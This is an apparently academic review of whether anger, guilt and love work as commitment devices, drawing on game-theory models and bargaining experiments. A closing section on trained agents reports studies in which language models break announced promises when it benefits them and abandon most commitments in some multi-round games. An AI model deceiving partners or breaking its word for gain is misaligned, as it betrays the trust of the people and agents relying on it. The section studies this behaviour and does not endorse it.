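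If scrutiny cost 0.4, the same calculation would give 90%. If it cost more than 2, cooperators who scrutinized their partners would earn less than mimics who dealt with each other, and cooperation would collapse. Frank concludes in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* that the more it costs to judge people's characters, the more defectors there will be.

The model doesn't explain how cooperation started, because it assumes that finding another cooperator reduces a cooperator's payoff by the same amount however rare cooperators are. Suppose instead that a cooperator meets a random partner, gives up 1 unit of payoff to learn his type, and then cooperates only if he is a cooperator. She averages 1 + 2*h*, where *h* is the cooperators' share of the population, while defectors always get 2. Cooperators therefore do better only if they already make up more than half of the population. Cooperation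 might have started among relatives who mostly dealt with each other, but that relies on a different explanation of cooperation.

Ross and Dumouchel (2004) raise a more basic objection in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*. They argue that emotions can't act as commitment devices in a prisoner's dilemma, only in assurance games, where each player wants to cooperate if the other will. The indirect approach greatly weakens this objection, because two guilt-prone players may face a prisoner's dilemma in money but an assurance game in what they actually want.

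### Can mimics ruin the signal?

Mimics could also displace people who really are prone to anger. Suppose everyone in a population is prone to anger and looks it, so proposers offer $4. A mutant who looks just as fierce but would accept $1 also gets $4. If a proposer offers $1 by mistake, the mimic takes it and the angry types don't, so mimics slowly become more common.

Proposers may tolerate mimics for a long time. If a share *m* of angry-looking people are mimics, offering one of them $1 earns the proposer $9*m* on average, while offering $4 earns him $6. The low offer earns more only when *m* is above two thirds. At that point the genuinely angry reject it and get nothing while the mimics get $1, so the genuine ones die out and an angry face no longer predicts that someone will reject a low offer.

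Frank's main reply is that people have little control over some signs of emotion. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) gives the example of blushing. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but people known to blush have a great advantage in situations that require trust. How well people can read such signs is an empirical question.

Poor voluntary control isn't enough, though. A harmless hoverfly can't control its stripes, yet it looks like a wasp because its ancestors did better the more they resembled wasps. People could likewise have evolved to blush at the right moments without feeling guilt. So the reply also requires that evolution could not easily produce the sign without the feeling. This is more plausible if the sign is a by-product of something the emotion needs, such as the arousal that prepares an angry person to fight and also makes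 his voice shake.

Another reply is that faking lowers the mimic's payoff. In Frank's model, a small reduction makes no difference. If the disguise lowers the payoff by 0.5, mimics are still 1.5 ahead whenever nobody is checking, and the population still settles at 75% cooperators. To make mimicry unprofitable, the reduction must exceed 2 and must not apply to honest people as well.

Mimics might be at a disadvantage because mimicry requires more thinking than honesty does. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that allowing a wider range of strategies, including mimicry, undermines earlier proofs that concern for others can be stable. But it adds that learning and carrying out complicated strategies uses up an agent's resources, much as a larger brain requires an animal to eat more. An honest person doesn't need to keep track of whom he is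 deceiving. It is an open question whether this saving is large enough to protect honest people.

People can also learn about their partners over time. Suppose an observer has a 10% chance of discovering a partner's real temper each time they deal with each other. After three dealings the chance is about 27%, already above the 1/4 that a rare angry type needs. A mimic would have to keep faking his temper with everyone who knows him well.

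Learning from someone's record is also difficult. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2016) studied prisoner's dilemmas between strangers who each see a few of the other's past actions. They found that adding a small number of people committed to particular ways of playing destabilised all the mechanisms earlier work had proposed for sustaining cooperation. Past actions can be ambiguous too, because someone who defected may have been cheating an honest partner or punishing a dishonest one.

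Collins suggests that cheats may be rare because too many get caught and lose their reputations. If so, facial expressions matter less than Frank thought, and a calculating person who expected to need a good reputation would also have reason to behave well.

A person's record is more useful for judging their promises than their threats. If a trustee keeps the money, the investor can warn others. But if Jones's temper has always kept thieves away, he has never had to prosecute anyone, so his record looks the same as that of a man who would never prosecute but, by luck, has never been robbed.

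## Do human emotions bind people, and can others see it?

To work as a commitment device, anger has to bind the person who feels it and be visible to others beforehand, but either condition can hold without the other. A responder may reject an offer that the proposer expected her to take, and a responder who would have accepted $1 may still frighten the proposer with an angry face. Most experiments therefore test only one of the two conditions.

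### Do people reject unfair offers out of anger?

Responders in ultimatum games typically demand more than 25% of the money, and most proposers offer 30% to 50%, according to a summary by Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025). Responders reject fewer low offers when they think they are playing against a computer, as *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* notes, so they are reacting to more than the small sum.

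A rejection in the ultimatum game also punishes the proposer and leaves both players with the same amount, so a responder might calmly reject an offer because she cares about fairness. Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues removed both reasons for rejecting in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009). In their impunity game, a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing, but the proposer keeps his share. In their private impunity game, he also never learns what she did. Still, 30–40% of responders rejected unfair offers in both games, compared with 60–70% in the ordinary ultimatum game. Yamagishi and colleagues concluded that anger or moral disgust leads people to disregard the immediate consequences of their actions, which helps them keep a reputation for reliability over time.

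Takagishi and colleagues reported a similar rate in *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game*. Their 15 participants rejected about 45% of unfair offers while in a brain scanner, and the right anterior insula became active when they did. The researchers took this activity as a sign of emotion, but the insula is also active in many other situations, and 15 people is a small sample.

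Yamagishi's private game may not have felt private. Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, pointed out that participants handed their sealed decisions to an experimenter or entered them on a computer, so they may have suspected that somebody would find out. Ma and colleagues recruited 427 students in Hefei, China. Each student took an envelope containing an offer and some cash into a cubicle, and either kept the cash or left it in the envelope. The students believed that real proposers had made the offers, though the experimenters had invented them. Of the 355 students who got an offer of 2 yuan out of 10, these shares rejected it:

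| | Proposer would learn of it | Proposer would not learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter in the cubicle | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| Nobody in the cubicle | 52.6% | 31.3% |

Nearly a third of the students gave up the money when nobody could ever know, and more than half did when they had any kind of audience. So concern for reputation seems to explain many rejections, but not all.

It's less clear that anger explains the rest. The students also filled in an unpaid questionnaire about other possible offers. In the fully private version, 35.9% said they would reject 2 yuan out of 10, but 23.9% said they would reject 8 yuan, which is very unlikely to have made them angry. Carelessness doesn't explain this well, since only 7.6% rejected an even split. Some people seem to turn down unequal offers, whether low or high, for reasons that have little to do with feeling cheated.

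*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) reports the most serious failure to replicate Yamagishi's result. In the experiment, 156 students in Utrecht, half of them proposers and half responders, played 48 games with changing partners. Proposers could offer an even split or 20%. They didn't know whether they were playing the ultimatum or the impunity game, and they learned only their total earnings at the end. Responders rejected 33.3% of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5% in the impunity game, even though they said those offers made them angrier in the impunity game.

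Yamagishi and colleagues had attributed earlier low rejection rates to one experiment not using the words "accept" and "reject". Buskens and colleagues did use those words, so that explanation doesn't work here. Repetition might have made a difference, since students may stop taking unfair offers personally after a dozen of them. The anger was also mild, averaging 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4.

The commitment theory doesn't require people to reject offers in the impunity game, however. The proposer loses nothing if the responder rejects, so a threat to do so wouldn't deter anybody. In the model by Battigalli and colleagues, an angry person wants to reduce the other player's payoff. She can't do that in the impunity game, so she takes the money however angry she is. The low rejection rate counts against the idea that anger makes people lash out regardless of the consequences, but not against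 the idea that it makes them willing to give up money for revenge.

A more damaging result comes from the ultimatum game itself. Four responders in each session wore sensors that recorded their brain activity and the muscles they used to frown and smile. Unfair offers made them frown slightly more, but frowning didn't predict who would reject. Responders whose resting brain activity suggested that they were prone to anger didn't reject more often either. Buskens and colleagues concluded that people reject unfair offers because they want to repay unfairness, and that anger accompanies this preference without driving it. Such a preference could still make a threat credible, but the credibility wouldn't come from the felt anger.

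One experiment suggests that people don't avoid finding out they've been cheated as a way to protect themselves from their own anger. *Deliberately ignoring inequality to avoid rejecting unfair offers* (Offer, Mischkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,370 participants. Some responders didn't know how much money the proposer had started with, but could find out for free. The 53% who chose not to look rejected only 6% of offers, while those who looked rejected 39% of unfair offers. Together, the two groups rejected 21%, which was not significantly different from the rate among people who learned the truth automatically. If hot-tempered people had avoided looking so that they would accept the money, the overall rate should have been lower. Instead, people who would punish an unfair offer seem to have wanted to know, while those who would have accepted it anyway didn't bother to look.

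Responders reject unfair offers less often when they can send the proposer a message about how they feel. So for some people, rejecting an offer is partly a way to complain, and having a cheaper way to complain weakens the threat of rejection.

### Does guilt make people keep promises?

In their trust game, Charness and Dufwenberg let some trustees send the truster a message before she decided whether to trust them. They also recorded what each player expected the other to do and believe. Promises made trustworthy behaviour more common, and the recorded beliefs fitted the theory that people try to meet others' expectations to avoid guilt.

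*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a replication that tests whether the trustees only wanted to look good to the experimenters. It used a double-blind procedure, which hid each participant's choices from the experimenters too, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. Being watched seems to matter less for promises in this game than it did for rejections in Hefei.

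Simply saying "I promise" has little effect, though. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg let trustees send only a ready-made promise or nothing. Players then behaved much as they did without messages. A promise in the trustee's own words may lead the truster to expect more, or the trustee may feel more bound by it because he wrote it.

Vanberg (2008) argued that the earlier evidence didn't show whether people kept promises because they felt guilty about disappointing someone or because they wanted to keep their word. In his experiment, he gave some trustees a new partner after the messages had gone out. The new partner had often received a promise too, but from another trustee. Trustees kept their own promises more often than they honoured promises another trustee had made, even though their partners expected about as much in both cases. This suggests that people care about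 keeping their word regardless of what the other person expects.

Other experiments measured guilt more directly. *Moral emotions and partnership* (2013) used psychological scales to measure how prone people were to guilt and shame. Those who tended to judge their own misdeeds harshly behaved better towards a partner, even after the researchers controlled for promises and beliefs. Ketelaar and Au (2003) found that, among people who had acted selfishly in the first round of a bargaining game, those who felt guilty about it cooperated more in the next round, even when it came a week later. A feeling that still affects behaviour after a week could help someone keep a promise long after making it. But neither study randomly assigned people to feel guilty about a real betrayal, so people who feel guilt easily may just be kinder to begin with.

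### Can people recognise a commitment in advance?

An angry face helps a bargainer only if people take it seriously. In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, Reed, DeScioli and Pinker (2014) showed proposers in an ultimatum game a written threat from the responder and a short film of an angry or neutral face. Some threats demanded half the money, which proposers would find believable anyway, and others demanded 70%. The angry face raised offers when the demand was 70% but made no difference when it was half.

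The theory predicts this, because a signal of commitment should matter most when people would otherwise doubt the threat. The study shows that people respond to angry faces, but because the experimenters chose which expression each proposer saw, it didn't test whether people with angry faces reject more offers.

van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014), in *Predictably Angry*, tested exactly that. They took photos and videos of responders before telling them what game they would play. They then showed observers pairs of responders, one who had gone on to reject a low offer and one who had accepted, and asked which was which. The observers did better than chance, especially when the person who rejected had been angry about the offer. Nobody had provoked the responders when the researchers took the pictures, so something in their ordinary appearance gave their tempers away. The study also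 found that angry responders were more likely to reject, which the frown measurements in Utrecht did not show.

The classic test for cooperation is by Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993). They put 99 strangers into groups of three to talk for 30 minutes. Everyone knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, so anyone planning to defect had a reason to seem trustworthy. After talking, the players predicted each other's choices, and their 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

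Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar experiments. In the first, with 60 students in groups of three or four, they found no sign that people could predict each other. Predictions beat chance in the second experiment, with 84 students, and in the third, with 158. Sparks and colleagues then combined all three experiments with Frank's original study and two others.

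Across the six studies, the odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for partners who cooperated as for partners who defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). For example, a player who expected 70% of defectors to cooperate would expect about 84% of cooperators to do so. Sparks and colleagues left out players who openly promised to defect, because their partners always predicted their choices correctly.

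The odds ratio of 2.19 limits how large *p*, the chance that an observer can tell what type of person he is dealing with, could be. If people read a partner correctly with probability *p* and otherwise guess, *p* is at most about 0.19, however often they guess "cooperate". The top of the confidence interval allows a *p* of up to about 0.31. In the earlier model of the $10 ultimatum game, rare angry types needed a *p* above 0.25 to spread, but once they were common, even a very small *p* could sustain them. The comparison is loose, because the experiments were about cooperation and the model is about anger. Still, it suggests that half an hour's conversation may be enough to sustain a disposition that is already common, but perhaps not enough for a rare one to spread.

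The accuracy may also come from what people say. *Defectors cannot be detected during "small talk" with strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) describes an experiment in which groups of three students chatted without knowing that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. The students then couldn't predict each other's choices better than chance. Neither could people who watched recordings and knew about the game. Viewers who didn't know about it came closer to beating chance, but they were significantly accurate only about people of the opposite sex. Crossed arms, leaning back and touching the hands or face, which other researchers had proposed as signs of a coming defection, didn't predict it.

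When people know that a game is coming, they can discuss it and make promises, and a partner can listen for a hesitant or evasive answer. That is still useful, but it is much more limited than Frank's idea that an honest person's face reveals his honesty whatever the conversation is about.

### Do people fake anger?

*Gaming Emotions in Social Interactions* (Andrade and Ho, 2009) reports three experiments on whether people misrepresent their emotions to influence others. Participants exaggerated their anger when it could get them a better deal. In other experiments, bargainers exaggerated disappointment more than anger, particularly when the other side had more power.

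Reed told PsyPost that facial expressions are harder to control than words, which is why he thinks they can make words believable. So the possibility of exaggeration gives people more reason to doubt a bargainer who says he is furious than one who looks furious. But someone who is slightly annoyed and acts enraged may be much harder to catch than someone who acts enraged and feels nothing.

### What happens after someone breaks a promise?

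Guilt can lead people who have betrayed someone to make amends. In *Predictable and predictive emotions* (2014), Schniter and Sheremeta had people play two trust games in a row and report their emotions after the first. Trustees who broke a promise in the first game could send another message before the second. Many apologised or made a new promise, and investors often trusted them again. The reported emotions predicted who would apologise and who would be willing to trust again.

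Trust repair of this kind saves a relationship that both sides could still profit from. It also weakens the original threat, because a trustee who expects an apology to work has less to fear from cheating once.

Punishment can also cause guilt. Reuben and van Winden studied a "power-to-take" game, in which one player claims part of another's income and the other can then destroy some of that income. Players who took an amount they themselves considered unfair felt more shame and guilt, particularly if the other player punished them, and these feelings led them to claim less afterwards. So punishment doesn't always start a feud, and it seems to work best on people who already think they did wrong.

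In *Guilty repair sustains cooperation, angry retaliation destroys it*, participants played a repeated game about sharing electricity at home. Anger led to retaliation and more defection, while guilt restored cooperation. Selfish and prosocial players reported similar anger when others used too much electricity, but prosocial players were less likely to act on it. How angry someone feels is therefore a poor guide to whether they will retaliate, unless you also know what else they care about.

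### Does love reduce interest in other partners?

Gonzaga and colleagues (2008), in *Love, Desire, and the Suppression of Thoughts of Romantic Alternatives*, asked people in relationships to think about an attractive person other than their partner and then to put that person out of their minds. Those who wrote about their love for their partner were better at suppressing these thoughts than those who wrote about their sexual desire for their partner. They also remembered fewer details of what had made the other person attractive.

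This supports Frank's view that love makes people less inclined to look elsewhere, but nobody in the experiment had to turn down a real alternative partner. The experiment also measured love's effect over minutes, while a relationship has to last for years.

In an earlier paper, *Love and the Commitment Problem in Romantic Relations and Friendship* (2001), Gonzaga and colleagues studied whether love is visible. When couples talked, people who felt more love nodded, smiled, gestured and leaned forward more, and their partners judged them to be more loving. These signs are fairly easy to fake, though, so they would be poor protection against a deceitful partner.

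### Which marks have the best support?

For anger, the best-supported mark is that other people's conduct provokes it. Unfair offers provoked anger even in the Utrecht experiment, which found little sign that anger drives rejection. People clearly pay to punish, but researchers dispute whether anger makes them do it. Strangers can sometimes recognise a hot temper, though the evidence is limited. Most of these experiments can't show whether anger lasts, because responders decide soon after seeing the offer.

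That gap matters even more for vengefulness, which has to outlast the injury. People in the electricity game retaliated over repeated rounds, but none of these studies shows anyone holding a grudge for months and then accepting a loss to act on it.

The best-supported claim about guilt is that it binds people against their present interest. Trustees pass up money to keep their promises even when the experimenters can't see what they do, and guilt-prone people behave better than others. There is also some evidence that guilt lasts. Guilt fits the first mark less well, since people usually feel guilty about their own conduct, though another person's trust often gives them something to feel guilty about. It is less certain how well others can see who is prone to guilt, because the successful predictions may have depended on what people said about the game.

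Like guilt, love has the most support on the second mark, but the evidence for love is thinner. Thinking about a loved partner makes it easier to forget a potential rival to that partner for a few minutes, but doing so is far less demanding than staying when a better partner is available.

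## Do reputation and bargaining explain these emotions better?

The simplest rival to the commitment theory is that a person who will deal with the same people again may have good reason to retaliate. If turning down $1 today gets her $4 tomorrow, a patient, calm person would turn it down, so anger isn't needed to explain the refusal.

### Reputation and the folk theorem

Suppose Ann and Bob play the $3, $1, $5 prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability δ that they will play another. Each plans to cooperate until the other defects, and then to defect forever. Cooperating earns Bob $3 a round. Defecting earns him $5 once and $1 a round after that. Over the whole game, he expects

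3/(1 − δ) from cooperating, and 5 + δ/(1 − δ) from defecting.

Cooperating earns him at least as much on average as defecting whenever δ is 1/2 or more. If δ is 0.8, cooperating earns him $15 on average and defecting earns him $9.

Ann doesn't need a temper to carry out her threat. Once she expects Bob to defect in every round, she gets $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. The plans therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

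Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because it was well known among them before anyone published it. Roughly, if players care enough about the future, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets more than the worst the others could force on him, which here is $1 a round. So Ann and Bob could always cooperate, but they could also settle into a pattern where Bob cheats her every other round, with her averaging $1.50 a round and him $4. The theorem shows that retaliation can be in a player's interest, but it allows so many outcomes that it is little help in predicting how people will behave.

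For the same reason, a calm Jones could choose to prosecute if he weren't about to leave town. Prosecuting costs him an extra $100. Suppose it would deter all later thieves, but each of them would steal another $200 if he didn't prosecute. If the probability of one more thief is always δ, prosecuting pays when δ is above one third.

This argument is strong when people expect to keep meeting, but weaker when everyone knows which round is the last. Both players defect in that round, so by backward induction they defect in every earlier round too.

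Reputation can still matter in a short game if some people's anger is real. Suppose exactly two thieves will visit Jones. If everyone knows that he only cares about money, he won't prosecute the second thief, and the second thief learns nothing from seeing him prosecute the first. But if some people really are hot-tempered, the second thief might think Jones is one of them, so a calm Jones may prosecute the first thief to seem hot-tempered. Prosecuting costs him $100 and saves him $200 if it deters the second thief, so it is worth trying if the chance of success is better than even.

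Ann's threat to defect forever also has a problem. After Bob cheats, both would be better off agreeing to forget it and going back to $3 a round. If Bob expects Ann to see this, he has less to fear from cheating. A grudge makes her threat more believable because it makes her less willing to cooperate again.

### Anger as bargaining

Sell, Tooby and Cosmides (2009), in *Formidability and the logic of human anger*, tested the theory mentioned earlier that anger evolved as a way to bargain for better treatment, meaning that other people give more weight to the angry person's welfare. They call this the recalibrational theory.

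The weight that one person gives another's welfare, compared with his own, is called the welfare trade-off ratio. *A neurocomputational variable on welfare tradeoffs explains the function and form* expresses it as a rule. Bob will do something that benefits him by *b* and costs Ann *c* when

*b* > *w* × *c*,

where *w* is his ratio towards her. If *w* is 1, he counts her losses as equal to his own gains. If it is 0.5, he will take a dollar for himself unless it costs her $2 or more. At zero he ignores her losses completely, and if *w* is negative he will pay to hurt her.

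According to the theory, people get angry when someone's behaviour implies a lower ratio than they expected. CEP's *Anger*, an introduction from the research centre where the theory was developed, gives the example of a ruined silk scarf. You probably wouldn't be very angry if I used your scarf as a tourniquet to save my child's life, but you would be if I used it to wipe ketchup off my face because the napkins were too far away. Suppose the scarf was worth $100 to you and not having to reach for a napkin was worth $1 to me. Then my *w* is below 0.01. You'd learn almost nothing about my *w* from the tourniquet, because I'd have used the scarf that way even if I valued your welfare as much as mine.

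Righi and Silva Júnior (2025), in *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*, tested this by asking 225 people in Brazil about imaginary conflicts. People were angrier when they lost more, when the offender had targeted them deliberately, and when he had gained less from the offense. These results matched earlier ones from six societies, including the Shuar of the Ecuadorian Amazon. The finding about the offender's gain is hard to explain if anger is a reaction to inequality, since a larger gain should then make people angrier.

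The theory also predicts that people with more bargaining power will be more prone to anger. Sell and colleagues measured how much people could lift, how hard they could grip and how strong they looked to others. Stronger men were more prone to anger, had been in more fights, felt entitled to better treatment and said they won more of their conflicts. They were also more supportive of military force, even though their own strength wouldn't affect the outcome. Women who considered themselves more attractive showed most of the same tendencies, but they hadn't been in more fights.

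An independent test gave weaker results. Price, Dunn and colleagues, in *Anthropometric Correlates of Human Anger*, used a body scanner to measure 118 people, mostly students. They found few of the expected relationships until they excluded the 27 participants over 23. Among the remaining 40 men, those with more upper-body muscle were more prone to anger and more in favour of political aggression, but they hadn't been in significantly more fights. The researchers excluded the older participants after seeing the results for the full sample, so this is limited support. *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model* provides some evidence from outside universities, reporting that stronger Aka hunter-gatherers had a reputation among their peers for being angrier.

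These findings seem to count against the commitment theory. Suppose a cheat takes $100, and getting it back would cost a strong man $50 and a weak man $150. The strong man would get it back even if he weren't angry. Only the weak man needs anger to make his threat credible, so the theory seems to predict that weak men would be angrier.

The correlation between strength and anger doesn't tell us which theory is right, because the commitment theory can also explain why the weakest people are slow to anger. The weak man loses more when his temper fails to deter anyone. As with Jones, his temper pays only if cheats recognise it more than one time in three. For someone even weaker, who would have to spend $300, it pays only if cheats recognise it more than two times in three.

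The two theories mostly answer different questions. The recalibrational theory is much better at explaining what makes people angry and what calms them down. But it doesn't explain why anyone believes an angry person who would lose more by carrying out his threat than he could gain from it.

### Revenge and forgiveness

In *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (2013), McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak extend this approach to what people do after being harmed. They distinguish the monitored welfare trade-off ratio, which is the weight someone gives your welfare when you might find out what they did and respond, from the intrinsic ratio, which is the weight they give it even when you can't. Someone who is polite to a feared colleague but insults him behind his back has a high monitored ratio towards him and a low intrinsic one.

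Revenge raises the offender's monitored ratio, because he learns that hurting you brings retaliation. But it can also start a feud or turn a friend into an enemy. Forgiveness can raise his intrinsic ratio without hurting him, by showing that you know he harmed you but would still like to get on with him. Which response is better depends on how likely he is to harm you again and how much the relationship is worth.

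There is good evidence that people take these things into account. In one experiment that McCullough and colleagues describe, a stooge harshly criticised male students' essays, and a day later the students could give him what they thought were electric shocks. Those who expected to swap places with him afterwards gave weaker shocks. In another study, people who placed more value on their relationship with someone who had hurt them forgave that person faster over the following 100 days, even after the researchers controlled for how painful the offence was and whether the offender had apologised. However, the researchers measured the relationship's value partly by asking whether victims had thought about what they still liked about it, which might itself be a sign of forgiveness.

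McCullough and colleagues also acknowledge the problem that Frank and Hirshleifer raised. Someone who took revenge last time doesn't have to take it next time, so past revenge will deter people only if they think it reveals a lasting disposition. A person who recalculates after each injury doesn't have one.

In a commentary published with the article, Aureli and Schaffner suggest that most revenge needs no complicated calculation. Past dealings with someone change how you feel about them, and that feeling guides how you treat them. If this is right, emotions may be how people follow a reputation strategy. Acting on emotion would still differ from calculating when circumstances change, because anger can continue after retaliation has stopped being useful.

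### Constrained maximization

Ross and Dumouchel object more fundamentally that Frank's theory rests on bad game theory. They think it depends on constrained maximization, an idea the philosopher David Gauthier proposed in 1986. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even if cheating them would benefit her more, as long as cooperating leaves her better off than if everyone defected. Gauthier argued that it is rational to become such a person, because others who recognise what she is like will cooperate with her. He concluded that it is also rational to act like one when she could gain by cheating.

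Ross and Dumouchel agree with the game theorist Ken Binmore that this makes no mathematical sense. In a prisoner's dilemma, Ann gets $5 by cheating a cooperative Bob and only $3 by cooperating with him. If she would still rather cooperate, the payoffs don't include everything she cares about, so the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. It also isn't one if her choice somehow changes his, because the players in a prisoner's dilemma choose independently.

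Gauthier's last step is also doubtful. It might be rational for the kidnapper's victim to take a pill that would force her to keep her promise, but it doesn't follow that keeping the promise is rational if she hasn't taken the pill.

I think this objection succeeds against Gauthier, but Frank's theory can do without constrained maximization. Suppose Ann would feel guilty about cheating a cooperator, and would pay $3 to avoid the feeling. These are now her payoffs:

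| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Ann defects | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |

Ann is still an ordinary maximizer, but she now prefers to cooperate if Bob will. If Bob has the same preference, they are playing an assurance game, and Ross and Dumouchel accept that emotions can act as commitment devices in such games.

They see emotions as social signals rather than inner states, and think the signals get their meaning from cultural conventions. Two guilt-prone players could still both defect if each expects the other to, so a friendly expression might help them settle on cooperation. A related conference paper, *Emotions, Signalling and Strategic Coordination*, argues that emotional signals are especially useful in bargaining because they show how strongly people want things. If Bob gets furious whenever Ann mentions the house but shrugs about the car, she learns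 that he is likely to give way on the car.

Mimics can smile too, so a smile tells Ann something only if people who smile are more likely to feel guilty about cheating. The signalling explanation therefore still depends on that inner disposition. It also doesn't easily explain why some students in Hefei turned down money when nobody could find out.

### Where the accounts predict different behaviour

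The clearest contrast is between someone who calculates the effect on her reputation and someone bound by an emotion.

| Situation | Calculating agent | Agent bound by anger or guilt |
|---|---|---|
| A single meeting that nobody else will hear about | Takes whatever pays now | May still punish or keep a promise |
| A chance to retaliate in secret | Does so only if the act itself pays | May pay to hurt the wrongdoer anyway |
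| A known last round | Stops punishing and starts cheating | May carry on as before |
| Rising cost of retaliation | Stops when the cost exceeds the future benefit | Stops later, when the cost also exceeds the value of satisfying the emotion |
| A more valuable relationship | Forgives if retaliation would endanger it, but may punish to improve it | May hold a grudge even when forgiving would pay |

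Evidence from people who meet only once favours the emotional explanation. In a public goods game, players can put money into a pool that the experimenters multiply and divide equally, so each player is tempted to let the others pay. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter moved players into new groups after every round, and people still paid to punish those who contributed little. Such punishment seems to be personal, since only 10% of players in a one-shot version by Carpenter and Matthews punished anyone outside their own group. McCullough and colleagues also cite several studies in which punishment didn't decline as the end of the game approached.

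It is harder to judge whether people retaliate in secret. People retaliate more when somebody is watching, and an argument in the street between two men is twice as likely to turn violent if a third person is there. This supports the reputation account, but it doesn't show that people never retaliate in private. The Hefei experiment can't settle this either, because rejecting an offer there cost the proposer nothing. A better test would let people hurt a wrongdoer without anyone learning who did it.

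Raising the price of retaliation helps show why people retaliate only if the experimenter also knows how much they expect to gain from it later. Suppose retaliating would bring Ann $2 in better treatment later, and she would pay another $3 for the satisfaction. She stops retaliating once it costs more than $5, while a calculating person, who cares only about the later benefit, stops once it costs more than $2. Both retaliate less as the price goes up. If there is no future benefit, the calculating person won't pay anything, but Ann will still pay up to $3.

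The value of the relationship is difficult to use as a test for a similar reason. People who expect to deal with each other for years have more to lose from a quarrel but also more to gain from teaching the other person to behave, so a calculating person could either forgive or retaliate. The most telling case would be someone who holds a grudge even though the offender can't repeat the offence and both would gain from making up.

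McCullough and colleagues explain the evidence from one-shot games by arguing that anger evolved when people mostly dealt with the same few others, so it still makes them punish strangers they will never meet again. That may well be true, but it conflicts with the claim that nothing has to bind the agent, because someone who takes a loss to punish a stranger for no future benefit is carrying out a threat that a calculating person would abandon.

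Researchers still disagree about why such anger evolved. It may have helped the avenger because people who suffered his revenge, or heard about it, learned to treat him better. Or it may have helped because people could see his temper before he had ever taken revenge. Observers picked out hot-tempered responders from photos and videos without any record of past revenge, which is some evidence that the second explanation is possible.

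## Do trained agents face the same commitment problem?

An AI agent may not need anything like anger to carry out a threat. In reinforcement learning, developers score the results of an agent's actions and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it takes high-scoring actions more often. This produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action from what the agent observes. The parameters stop changing when training ends, so an agent that has learned to reject any offer below $4 will still reject $1 a year later, even if doing so no longer brings any benefit.

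This suggests that the commitment problem takes a different form for machines. Jones has to decide on the day whether to go to court, and is tempted then to stay at home. An agent with a fixed policy doesn't reconsider, so it is already committed. The equivalent of temptation comes earlier, in training. Each time the agent rejects $1, it scores $1 less than it could have, and training then adjusts it to be slightly more likely to accept next time. A language model that reasons before it acts is closer to Jones, because it can work out that a threat is no longer worth carrying out and then drop it.

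This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, and its claim about fixed policies is too simple. A chess program's parameters don't change during a game, but it still calculates the consequences of each move. A language model's parameters normally stay the same after training too. The commitment problem depends on whether the agent works out the consequences when it chooses, and some agents with fixed policies do.

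An agent that doesn't recalculate is also committed to its bad habits. If it has learned to accept $1, it will keep accepting $1, and anyone who knows this will offer no more. As in the evolutionary models, a costly threat benefits the agent only if others respond to it, and occasional low offers weaken the agent's tendency to carry it out. Training usually produces such offers, because agents try some actions at random.

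### Do language models reason their way out of threats?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models that reason at length before answering with models that don't. In one game, the model could pay to punish a player who had failed to cooperate with somebody else. OpenAI's GPT-4o punished in 98 of 100 trials, while its reasoning model o1 punished in 59. When the model itself was the victim, GPT-4o punished in 13 and o1 in 4. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning model.

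DeepSeek's and Anthropic's reasoning models punished less than the ordinary versions when they were the victims, but more on behalf of others and in the ultimatum game. In that game, DeepSeek's reasoning model rejected offers below about 22% of the money, compared with 10% for the ordinary version. So reasoning doesn't always weaken punishment, but it did reduce cooperation in all four companies' models.

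Two models can differ in more than how much they reason, so Li and Shirado also varied the number of reasoning steps in GPT-4o alone. It contributed to a one-shot public goods game 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time after 15 steps. However, one step in their example was to "ensure self-interest", which may have pushed the model towards keeping the money. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise found less cooperation among reasoning models when agents could choose to join a group that punished free-riders.

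The experiments show whether reasoning makes a model less willing to punish at a loss to itself, but not whether it makes a model back down from a threat, because none of these models had made one beforehand. In a repeated game, reasoning could even support a threat. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that reasoning agents can converge towards Nash equilibrium play when they meet repeatedly. The folk theorem shows that such an equilibrium can include retaliation. Reasoning should mainly undermine threats that an agent would lose more by carrying out than it could gain later.

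*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested promises more directly. Researchers assigned each model a public announcement of what it would do, showed it everyone's announcements and then let it choose in private. Leading models readily broke these promises when it benefited them. The paper suggests that they would probably break their own promises too. But ready-made promises also had little effect on people in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiments, so the result may not extend to promises that models make themselves.

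The same model can be reliable in one game and unreliable in another. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports how often groups of identical models broke their commitments over ten rounds. Llama agents broke 98% of their commitments in a game about splitting a restaurant bill but only 10% in a game about a shared resource. Behaviour can also change within a game while the model's parameters stay the same. In a public goods game, GPT agents broke 97% of their commitments in the first round and 5% in the last. This drop doesn't necessarily mean they became more generous, since an agent can also keep its word by announcing a selfish plan and following it.

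### Code instead of a face

People look for signs of a temper in faces and voices, but a computer program could show its code.

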